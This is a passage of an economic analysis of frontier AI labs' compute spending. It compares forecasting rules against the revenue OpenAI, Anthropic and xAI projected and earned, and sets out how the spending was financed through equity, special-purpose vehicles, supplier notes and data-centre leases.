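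The implied beliefs may also be wrong. Wachter and Wachter list a bubble like the one in fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s as one possibility, and they note that the boom appears in investment data but not yet in productivity data. Their figures imply that the five companies had about $900 billion of capital at the end of 2025. At 40 cents a year per dollar, that capital would need to earn about $360 billion a year after running costs, though part of that would come from ordinary cloud computing and retail.

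### Races and optimism

In that calculation, each company ignores its rivals when deciding how much to spend. In a race, looking ahead can lead companies to spend more than the industry as a whole can justify. Suppose five labs compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each lab's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each lab does best by spending $16 billion when the others do the same. It then has a one-in-five chance of winning $100 billion, so its expected profit is $4 billion. Together the labs spend $80 billion, even if a single lab could have built the winning product for much less.

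*The AI investment race* (2026), a Bank for International Settlements working paper, models such a contest in detail and calibrates the model to company accounts and published deals. In its cautious baseline, companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient level, or around three times when demand responds less to price. Companies that commit early to get a head start, often with borrowed money, also make an eventual bust more likely.

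If the four hyperscalers' $413 billion in 2025 was 1.5 times the efficient level, they should have spent about $275 billion. GATE's planner would have spent about ninety times that. Both models assume that investors look ahead, and they differ mainly in the gains those investors foresee. GATE's planner expects AI eventually to do all human work and counts every benefit, while the companies in the race model compete for a limited market. Together, the two models don't settle whether actual spending was too high or too low.

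Caballero's (2026) *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* suggests that correct foresight may not lead to a boom. In its model, AI capital moves income towards owners who save much of it, and their savings push down interest rates, which makes a large stock of AI capital worth keeping. But in an economy that starts with little AI capital, investors who price everything correctly have no reason to begin building. A period of excessive optimism can get building started. The economy returns to where it started if the optimism ends too early, but if it lasts long enough, the data centres remain useful even after valuations fall. The argument is theoretical and does not estimate how much companies should have spent in any year. For forecasters, it means that the same technology and the same rational investors could be consistent with two very different levels of spending.

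### Errors in opposite directions

With φ at 1, the revenue-tied proportional rule predicted about a sixth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on compute in 2025, while GATE's default run, which assumes perfect foresight, predicted about sixty times actual worldwide spending. The two ratios measure different kinds of spending, so they can't be combined exactly, but if the methods were treated as lower and upper bounds, the upper bound would be more than three hundred times the lower.

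Models with perfect foresight predict too much spending because their investors spend as soon as they can foresee sales, whereas under a revenue-tied rule spending rises only after sales do. The single-jump version of Wachter and Wachter's model also predicts too much in its first year, although it is fitted to total spending. In GATE, perfect foresight would have multiplied the world's spending on compute by about a hundred in a single year, while the hyperscalers' budgets less than doubled each year.

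## Spending compared with the revenue companies expected

Rules based on past revenue predicted too little spending, and GATE, whose planner knows the future, predicted far too much. A middle case is that labs spend a share of the revenue that they and their investors expect:

spending this year = forward ratio × revenue expected next year

The forward ratio corresponds to φ in the proportional rule. A fair test needs dated projections, because only a projection that existed when the budget was set could have influenced it. Labs show their projections to investors, and reporters obtain some of the figures.

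### What the labs projected

Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Projection | Reported in | Projected revenue | Actual revenue | Actual / projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | December 2022 | 0.2 | about 1 | 5 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | March 2025 | 12.7 | 13.07 | 1.03 |
| OpenAI, 2026 | March 2025 | 29.4 | about 35 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | February 2025 | 2.2 | 4.585 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | June 2026 | 10.9 | 11.555 | 1.06 |

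*OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI now expects $35 billion in revenue for 2026, including nearly $13 billion in the fourth quarter. That is about 16% above the company's previous forecast, which was therefore about $30 billion, little changed from March 2025.

OpenAI's $12.7 billion revenue forecast for 2025 was nearly right. Stan also gives an internal target of $10 billion, which the company beat by 31%.

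Anthropic's 2025 revenue was twice what its plan had projected. The plan's base case for 2027 was $12 billion and its optimistic case was $34.5 billion. Anthropic passed the base case in the first half of 2026, when Nolan puts its revenue at $16.3 billion, and by the end of September it had earned $33.2 billion, almost the optimistic figure for all of 2027. Its projections were much closer over short periods. With about two thirds of the second quarter of 2026 over, Anthropic expected $10.9 billion for the quarter, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, and the result was still 6% higher.

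In December 2025, Dario Amodei told Fortune (2026) that Anthropic's revenue would perhaps most likely pass OpenAI's within a year. It did so in the second quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $11.6 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion.

OpenAI's long-range projection drew the most disbelief. In 2024 the company projected revenue of $100 billion in 2029, and by April 2025 it had raised the figure to about $125 billion or slightly more. The journalist John Battelle called this "fantasy" in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!* (Battelle, 2025), because sales would have to more than double every year for five years. Sales then grew 3.5-fold in 2025 and should grow about 2.7-fold in 2026, to $35 billion. Growth of 54% a year from there would be enough to reach $129 billion in 2029. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026)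 reports that OpenAI expects about $105 billion in 2027, a level it had once planned for 2029.

xAI's record is worse. In February 2025 it projected $100 million for that year, and by June it projected $1 billion. Its revenue in the third quarter alone was $107 million, so the first projection was too low and the second was probably too high by a factor of two or three.

OpenAI was much less accurate about its own spending. In February 2026 it expected to burn $25 billion during the year, meaning it would pay out that much more cash than it took in. By December it expected to burn $45 billion, 80% more, while its revenue was only about 16% above forecast. Part of the extra money went on hardware, since 杨 also lists a custom AI chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device among the costs.

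### Ratios to the revenue that arrived

Dividing each year's spending by the next year's actual revenue shows what share of expected revenue a lab would have spent if it had forecast perfectly one year ahead. OpenAI's 2024 research and development expense was 60% of its 2025 revenue, and its compute bill was 54%. Anthropic's 2024 compute bill was 53% of its 2025 revenue. Both labs' compute spending equaled about half of the next year's revenue, even though their 2024 sales differed tenfold.

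The match didn't last. OpenAI's ratio for 2025 will be 0.49 if it earns $35 billion in 2026. Anthropic's will be at most 0.22, because that figure divides its $7.33 billion bill by only nine months of 2026 revenue, $33.2 billion. If fourth-quarter revenue equals third-quarter revenue, the ratio will be 0.15.

| Lab and year | Compute bill, $ billion | Over last year's revenue | Over next year's actual revenue | Over next year's projected revenue |
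|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2024 | 7 | 7.0 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| OpenAI 2025 | 17 | 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| OpenAI 2026 | 50 | 3.8 | n/a | 0.48 |
| Anthropic 2023 | 0.43 | n/a | 1.1 | n/a |
| Anthropic 2024 | 2.44 | 59 | 0.53 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic 2025 | 7.33 | 19 | 0.15 | 0.8–1.4 |

Anthropic's ratio fell from 1.1 to 0.53 to 0.15 in successive years, dropping below OpenAI's. Suppose a forecaster had known in advance that Anthropic would earn about $50 billion in 2026, and had assumed it would spend half that amount on compute a year earlier. The forecaster would have predicted a 2025 compute bill of $25 billion, more than three times the actual figure.

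Accounting explains little of the fall. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic reports its sales through cloud partners at the full price. If those partners keep a fifth of the price on half of all sales, excluding their share would lower revenue by 10% and raise a ratio of 0.15 to 0.16.

### Ratios to the revenue they expected

The last column of the table uses projections. Two of OpenAI's come from the March 2025 report, and the third is the $105 billion it now expects for 2027. Anthropic's 2024 bill is divided by its $2.2 billion projection for 2025. Dividing its 2025 bill requires a projection for 2026, which has to be interpolated. Growth at a constant rate from $2.2 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2027 gives $5.1 billion in 2026, and growth to the optimistic $34.5 billion gives $8.7 billion.

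OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, 2025 and 2026 was about half the revenue it expected for the following year. The ratio stayed between 0.48 and 0.58 while its compute spending rose sevenfold. Anthropic's ratio was about twice as high, at roughly 1.1 in both years, though the interpolation makes the second value uncertain.

Comparing the two labs over 2024 and 2025 gives the fairest measure of how stable each ratio is. The highest ratio of compute spending to past revenue was 13 times the lowest. For the next year's actual revenue, the highest ratio was a little under 4 times the lowest, and for projected revenue it was at most 2.6 times. The ratio to projected revenue therefore varied least across firms and years.

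This steadiness does not hold for every lab or for earlier years. OpenAI spent about $0.42 billion on computing and data in 2022, 2.1 times the revenue it projected for 2023. xAI used up $7.8 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2025. In June it had projected revenue of $1 billion for 2025 and $14 billion for 2029, which implies about $1.9 billion for 2026 at a constant growth rate. Its spending was at least four times that 2026 figure but about half of the 2029 projection.

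xAI's case shows that the horizon matters. A lab that buys chips and buildings has to earn the money back over several years, whereas a lab that rents can pay as it sells. Investors in a young lab may also care little about next year. PitchBook (2026) estimated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion made sense only if the company reached $345–450 billion of revenue in 2030, with gross margins of 40–50%. Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its compute commitments by the end of 2030. That is about 98 times its 2025 revenue, but only 1.0 to 1.3 times the revenue that the valuation required for the single year 2030.

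PitchBook's range is only a rough measure of expectations because it depends on its assumptions about margins and how investors price shares. Unlike a projection, which anyone can write, it is based on a price that investors had paid.

### Past revenue, expected revenue or a trend

A stable ratio is useful to a forecaster only if it predicts spending. The simplest way to check is to carry each lab's forward ratio from one year to the next, which makes spending grow as fast as expected revenue:

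S(t) = S(t − 1) × expected R(t + 1) / expected R(t)

OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $12.7 billion in 2025 to $29.4 billion in 2026. With these figures, the rule predicts a 2025 compute bill of $16.2 billion, compared with an estimated $17 billion. Applying the rule to 2026 requires a revenue projection for 2027. The projections circulating in 2025 were $55–60 billion, which give a predicted compute bill of $32–35 billion, well below the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed.

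Anthropic's projections imply growth of 2.3-fold a year in the base case and 4.0-fold in the optimistic case. The table shows the factor by which each forecast underpredicted the compute bill. Anthropic's range goes from the optimistic case to the base case. The columns for past revenue and the trend repeat the growth-matching rule and the 2.4-fold forecast.

| Lab and year | Past revenue growth | Expected revenue growth | 2.4-fold trend |
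|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2025 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI 2026 | 0.83 | 1.4–1.6 | 1.2 |
| Anthropic 2025 | 0.32 | 0.8–1.3 | 1.3 |
| Anthropic 2026 | 0.33 | 1.0–1.7 | 1.6 |
| Typical error | 2.0 | 1.2–1.4 | 1.3 |

Expected revenue predicts spending clearly better than past revenue does, but no better than a plain trend. OpenAI projected 2.3-fold revenue growth from 2025 to 2026, as did Anthropic in its base case. Both are almost the same as the trend's 2.4-fold growth, so four observations are too few to distinguish the two rules.

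They should have diverged in 2026, when OpenAI sharply raised its revenue expectations. With the newest projection of $105 billion for 2027, the rule predicts $61 billion of compute spending in 2026, which is about a fifth too high. But a forecaster could not have used that projection, because it became public in December, after OpenAI had done most of that year's spending.

The revisions to OpenAI's forecasts are better evidence that spending and expected revenue move together. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, an amount once projected for 2028 (Pritchard 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Expects to Burn $45 Billion in 2026*). It also expects to pass $100 billion of revenue in 2027 instead of 2029. Both dates moved two years earlier, so the $45 billion burn still comes one year before $100 billion of revenue. The earlier figures may come from different editions of OpenAI's plan, so the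 match could be partly coincidental.

OpenAI's revenue forecast for 2026 rose by about $5 billion, while its expected total outlay (revenue plus cash burn) rose from roughly $55 billion to $80 billion. A rule tied to the current year's sales explains little of the increase in outlay. A large upward revision to 2027 sales could explain much more.

### Projections written to raise money

Spending plans can also determine revenue projections. If a lab has already decided to spend $50 billion, and its investors will accept a budget of up to half of next year's sales, the lab will want to show them a projection of at least $100 billion. A forecaster who later divides the spending by the projected revenue will get 0.5 or less and may wrongly conclude that the lab based its budget on expected revenue.

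OpenAI's latest ratio is open to the same objection. According to Dina, the $105 billion behind it is also a figure OpenAI has given investors as it tries to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its compute plans have risen along with its sales forecasts, from the $600 billion by 2030 that it gave investors in February 2026 to the roughly $750 billion that 杨 reports.

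A finance team could produce the same pattern without trying to impress anyone, because computing capacity limits what a lab can sell. OpenAI had 0.6 gigawatts and a revenue run rate of $6 billion at the end of 2024, and 1.9 gigawatts and more than $20 billion a year later. That is roughly $10 billion a gigawatt in both years. A planner who multiplies next year's gigawatts by $10 billion gets a revenue projection proportional to planned capacity. The forward ratio is then stable because of how the projection was calculated, and it would be just as stable if the company had chosen its capacity for some other reason, such as keeping up with a rival.

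Leaked projections are also subject to selection. Battelle points out that the 2029 projection came from anonymous "potential and current investors", who had or might buy a stake in the company. High projections are also more newsworthy than low ones. Anthropic's optimistic case for 2027 was almost three times its base case, so a forecaster who saw only the optimistic case would calculate a forward ratio just over a third as large as the base case would give. OpenAI's $10 billion internal target for 2025 gives a 2024 ratio of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the $12.7 billion reported in the press. The internal target may have been deliberately easy to beat, so neither figure is certain to be what the company expected.

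The objection is weakest where sales exceeded the company's expectations, because a lab can't plan for sales it doesn't expect. Anthropic's revenue grew almost twelvefold in 2025, when its plan implied growth of between 2.3- and 4.0-fold in the years that followed. Its compute bill tripled, roughly in line with the growth it expected and far below the growth in its sales. Its heavy use of short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026 is consistent with the company having signed long contracts for fewer customers than it got. Cautious spending also fits Amodei's statement to Fortune in December 2025 that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

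But a lab that ignored revenue and tripled its compute every year would have produced the same figures for 2025. The unexpectedly high spending shows that spending did not closely follow sales, but either expected revenue or the compute growth trend could explain it.

OpenAI's plan for 2027 may help distinguish between the forecasting rules, since the projection is public before the year begins. OpenAI projects revenue of $105 billion and a cash burn of $40 billion, which imply an outlay of about $145 billion, 1.8 times the outlay for 2026. The trend implies faster growth, at 2.4-fold, as does the growth-matching rule, which would carry forward this year's 2.7-fold rise in revenue. If compute keeps its share of the outlay, OpenAI's compute bill would be about $90 billion on its own plan, $120 billion on the trend and $134 billion on the growth-matching rule. The plan may well prove too low,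 as OpenAI's forecast of cash burn did in 2026.

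## Who paid, and whether the gap shows foresight

OpenAI expects to pay out $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026. When a company spends more than it earns, the difference has to come from somewhere:

spending − revenue = new equity + new borrowing + bills put off + savings used up

A revenue-tied rule with φ below 1 in effect assumes that a growing company never needs the four terms on the right-hand side. Between 2023 and 2026, the labs and the companies that built for them used all four.

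### Selling shares

Equity is the simplest source of funding because the company never has to pay it back. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors got less than 7% of the company for three times what Anthropic spent on compute in the year to September. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Your AI Reference (2026). That is more than the $85 billion OpenAI expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 together, but the company is already seeking another $20 billion.

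A lab's valuation depends on the sales investors expect years from now, so selling shares is one way to use expected revenue to pay for computing today. If the valuation doubles, the lab can buy the same data centre by selling half as large a stake.

Anthropic had raised about $141 billion before it went public. Its operating losses from the start of 2024 to September 2026 came to about $12 billion, and Tully puts its cash and short-term investments after the May round at $122 billion. Most of the equity therefore backed contracts that were not yet due, rather than paying for past spending. The share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

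### Profits from other businesses

Through 2025, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together generated more cash from their businesses than they spent on buildings and equipment, so they needed no outside money. But S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecasts that free operating cash flow (cash from the business minus capital spending) will be negative in both 2026 and 2027 for all six hyperscalers it covers, and will not recover until 2029.

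The large AI builders can still borrow. KBRA, a credit-rating agency, finds that six of the seven it follows have debt and leases below 1.5 times earnings, though it warns that new contracts are reducing their capacity to borrow more. Alphabet has also sought to raise $85 billion by selling shares, as 张 reports in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*.

### Borrowing through someone else

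Companies that don't want debt on their own books often use a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists to own one asset. Meta set one up for its Hyperion data centre in Louisiana, and the investment firm Blue Owl owns 80% of the vehicle. It raised nearly $30 billion, and Meta promised a payment if Meta left the project early, according to The Information. With that promise, the debt received a credit rating only one notch below Meta's.

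Labs have weaker credit than Meta, so they need a more creditworthy company to back them. Semafor compares this to parents co-signing a first apartment lease. Google, for example, has backed Anthropic's leases at five data-centre sites.

### Suppliers that fund their customers

The companies that sell computing to the labs also invest in them, which helps fund the purchases. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met milestones, according to InterCapital, an investment firm. Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. If Amazon invests the full $25 billion, it will have supplied up to a quarter of the money Anthropic spends on its cloud under the agreement.

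Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding conditional on Anthropic's revenue. This is the closest any contract in the record comes to a revenue-tied rule, but reaching a target releases a lump sum of investors' money, not a share of sales. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so outsiders can't work out the ratio of funding to revenue.

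Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic in place of cash rent. The notes carry 9% annual interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. A $1 billion rent bill left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Rent settled this way still counts as compute spending, but Anthropic doesn't pay it out of that year's revenue.

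### Who loses on a $35 billion lease

Broadcom (2026) announced in June that the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would lead a $35 billion financing for more than a gigawatt of Anthropic's computing. A special-purpose vehicle buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent. Quartz (2026) describes the layers of debt, and 张 describes the thin layer of equity beneath them.

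| Layer | $ billion | Interest | Who covers a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 notes | 6 | 1 point above US Treasuries | Broadcom |
| A2 notes | 24 | 5.75% | Broadcom |
| B notes | 4.5 | 8.5% | Nobody |
| Equity | 0.8 | n/a | Nobody |

The rent must be at least $8 billion a year to repay the notes over five years. If Anthropic's sales disappoint, its shareholders lose money before anyone in the table does, because the company must keep paying rent from the cash they invested. The vehicle's investors lose money only if Anthropic stops paying and the chips then sell for less than the debt.

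Suppose that happens after two years. With equal yearly repayments, the vehicle would still owe $18 billion on the A notes and $2.7 billion on the B notes. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, the chips would be worth about $18.5 billion. Selling them would repay the A notes in full, but the B noteholders would lose $2.2 billion and the equity would be worth nothing. If the chips sold for half that amount, Broadcom would have to cover an $8.75 billion shortfall on the A notes, and the B noteholders would recover nothing.

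The second case is more likely, since Anthropic would probably default only when demand for AI was weak everywhere and other owners were selling chips too. Bank of America raised a similar worry when it downgraded Broadcom's credit, according to Longport's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom*. There is no mature resale market for these chips, and the platform relies mainly on one tenant. Broadcom would have to pay on its guarantee just as its chip orders fell sharply, and in May it had $65 billion of debt against $19.6 billion of cash. It has still gone ahead with the same kind of support for a second, larger lease, described in its *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026).

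The interest rates give a rough idea of how likely lenders thought a default was. The B notes pay 2.75 points more than the A2 notes. If a default wiped out the B notes, that extra interest would compensate for a default risk of somewhat under 3% a year beyond Broadcom's own. Lenders probably expected a lower risk than that, because they also charge for holding something risky and hard to sell. 张 notes that some bidders had to decide without seeing Anthropic's accounts.

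### Four explanations of the gap

Lenders and shareholders willing to pay in advance may have forecast the future correctly or incorrectly, or they may have had reasons other than a forecast.

| Explanation | Spending | Later revenue | Asset prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct foresight | Leads revenue by the time it takes to build | Arrives roughly as expected | No predictable crash |
| Over-optimism | Also leads revenue | Falls short, leaving idle capacity | High in the boom, then a fall |
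| Fear of losing to rivals | Follows rivals' budgets | Can grow fast, but price cuts eat the profit | Builders gain little from bigger budgets |
| Cash-rich firms spending what they have | Follows cash from other businesses | No particular link | Builders' shares fall when budgets rise |

The cash explanation comes from the economist Michael Jensen, who argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to spend it instead of returning it to shareholders. It fits the hyperscalers up to 2025, but less well in 2026, when their spending exceeded their cash and they borrowed to continue. It doesn't fit OpenAI or Anthropic, which had no other business to fund their spending.

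Simple over-optimism is hard to reconcile with the labs' sales, which met or beat their one-year plans in most of the cases on record. It is also hard to reconcile with rising chip rents, because idle capacity would have pushed them down. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (You, 2026) puts the rise in the hourly price of renting a chip at about 30% in the first months of 2026.

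But foresight wasn't exact either. Anthropic's expensive short-term compute rentals in 2026 suggest that it erred on the side of caution by planning for fewer customers than it got.

xAI is the awkward case. It built its first Colossus with hardly any sales and has since agreed to rent the whole site, equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, to Anthropic. As a bet on xAI's own models the cluster looks over-optimistic, and as a bet on the industry's demand it looks fine. Fear of rivals would explain why xAI built it so fast.

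Executives have said that this fear matters. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of investing too little was much greater than the risk of investing too much. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that being late was the bigger danger. However, executives can say such things to justify budgets they wanted for other reasons, and budgets that rise together may only reflect a simultaneous rise in customer demand.

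Share prices offer limited evidence on whether the spending showed foresight. Meta's shares fell by about a tenth after it raised its spending plans in April 2024, and again in October 2025, though the second time it also reported a large tax charge. Alphabet raised its plans on the same day in October and its shares rose. Investors seem to have distinguished between a company with cloud customers and one without, which would be unlikely in a general mania. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when American indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That shows investors had high expectations, but only later returns can show whether those expectations were correct foresight or over-optimism.

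OpenAI and Anthropic are also the labs that succeeded. Spending would look less far-sighted in a sample that included labs like Inflection AI, which raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and lost most of its staff to Microsoft within a year.

### When builders underrate each other

Firms can forecast demand correctly and still overbuild if each underestimates how much the others will build. Suppose the yearly rent on a unit of computing is $12 minus the number of units in existence, and owners need $4 to break even. With two units, the rent is $10. If firms also forecast construction correctly, they add six units and the rent falls to $4. If each expects the industry to build only three quarters of what it actually will, they add eight units and the rent falls to $2, half of what owners need.

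The best evidence comes from Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson's (2015) study of bulk cargo ships over several decades. When charter rates were high, owners paid high prices for ships and ordered many new ones. Rates had usually dropped by the time the new ships arrived a couple of years later, and money invested in the booms earned poor returns. Greenwood and Hanson needed two mistakes to explain the pattern. Owners expected strong demand to last longer than it did, and they underestimated how many ships their rivals would order.

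Gerard Hoberg and Gordon Phillips (2010) similarly found that high valuations and heavy investment preceded sharply lower cash flow in competitive American industries, but not reliably in concentrated ones. An experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999) suggests why. When success depended on skill, too many people entered a market with limited room, and many of them expected the entrants as a group to lose money but expected to profit themselves.

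AI computing has already had a small version of this. Renting an H100 cost as much as $8 an hour in 2023 and about $2 by late 2024, after many small cloud companies had bought the same chips at once. Newer chips account for some of the fall. Demand then caught up, and by 2026 prices were rising again. The research on competitive industries probably applies more to the companies renting out chips than to the frontier labs, because there are many such companies and only a few labs.

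### What builders could not buy

The example of ships shows why delays matter, and AI data centres have delays too. In an analysis of why compute spending should slow, Epoch AI estimates how long a lab waits for compute at each scale of investment.

| Investment | Main constraint | Wait, years |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About 0 |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 0.5 |
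| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 |
| $300 billion | A new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 |

These delays account for some of the gap even if labs were not overly optimistic. A lab whose revenue triples every year might plan to spend half of its revenue on a site in the year the site opens. If it has to commit two years earlier, the site costs 0.5 × 3² = 4.5 times its annual revenue at signing. That commitment would look reckless under a rule based on past sales, even if the lab's forecast were perfect.

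Epoch AI expects the delays to slow spending as well. Investors would rather build in steps and see what each step earns before deciding on the next, and the wait grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in scale. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth more than $15 billion in 2025 and was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but longer waits would delay it to about 2035. The estimate is rough, and xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years.

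No slowdown had appeared by 2026, when OpenAI's committed compute spending was almost three times the previous year's bill. One reason is that labs can take over compute that others were using. You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers had less than half. The world's stock tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's roughly quadrupled. If two labs with a 20% share keep quadrupling their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five.

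After that they can grow only as fast as the factories do. According to You's calculation, fourfold growth would then require the world's AI capital spending, already approaching $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

Shortages also distort the spending figures used in backtests. A company can spend only on what suppliers deliver, so recorded spending can fall short of what it wanted to spend. Microsoft's October cut to its guidance is an example, since nothing suggests it wanted to spend less. Where this happened, the underprediction factors understate how far desired spending exceeded the forecasts. Shortages can also inflate recorded spending, because a lab that outbids others for the same chips spends more without getting more computing.

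### Fixed bills and uncertain sales

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, describes the sceptics' worry that Anthropic must pay for its computing whatever happens, while its customers can leave whenever they like. Most of its computing contracts are non-cancellable. Dina reports that nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, and that many of its largest customers have no long-term contract.

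But Anthropic kept gaining customers. According to Tully, its revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times its level a year earlier, and it produced about $3.45 billion of free cash flow. The number of companies paying it more than $100,000 a year had reached 11,900, up from 950 in September 2025, so it now depends less on a few accounts. Nolan reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter and a loss of $567 million for the third. The loss included about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which the quarter would have shown a profit of about $1.4 billion.

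Those profits came before most of the contracts had begun. About $70 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, while revenue would be $68 billion if sales stayed at the third quarter's level. Anthropic therefore needs growth to balance its accounts, but it could survive for a while without it. It had $146.6 billion of cash and available credit at the end of September, and the share sale raised that to about $228 billion. That money would last between two and three years if revenue halved to $34 billion a year, other costs stayed near $20 billion, and Anthropic paid every commitment on schedule, at roughly $117 billion a year from late 2027.
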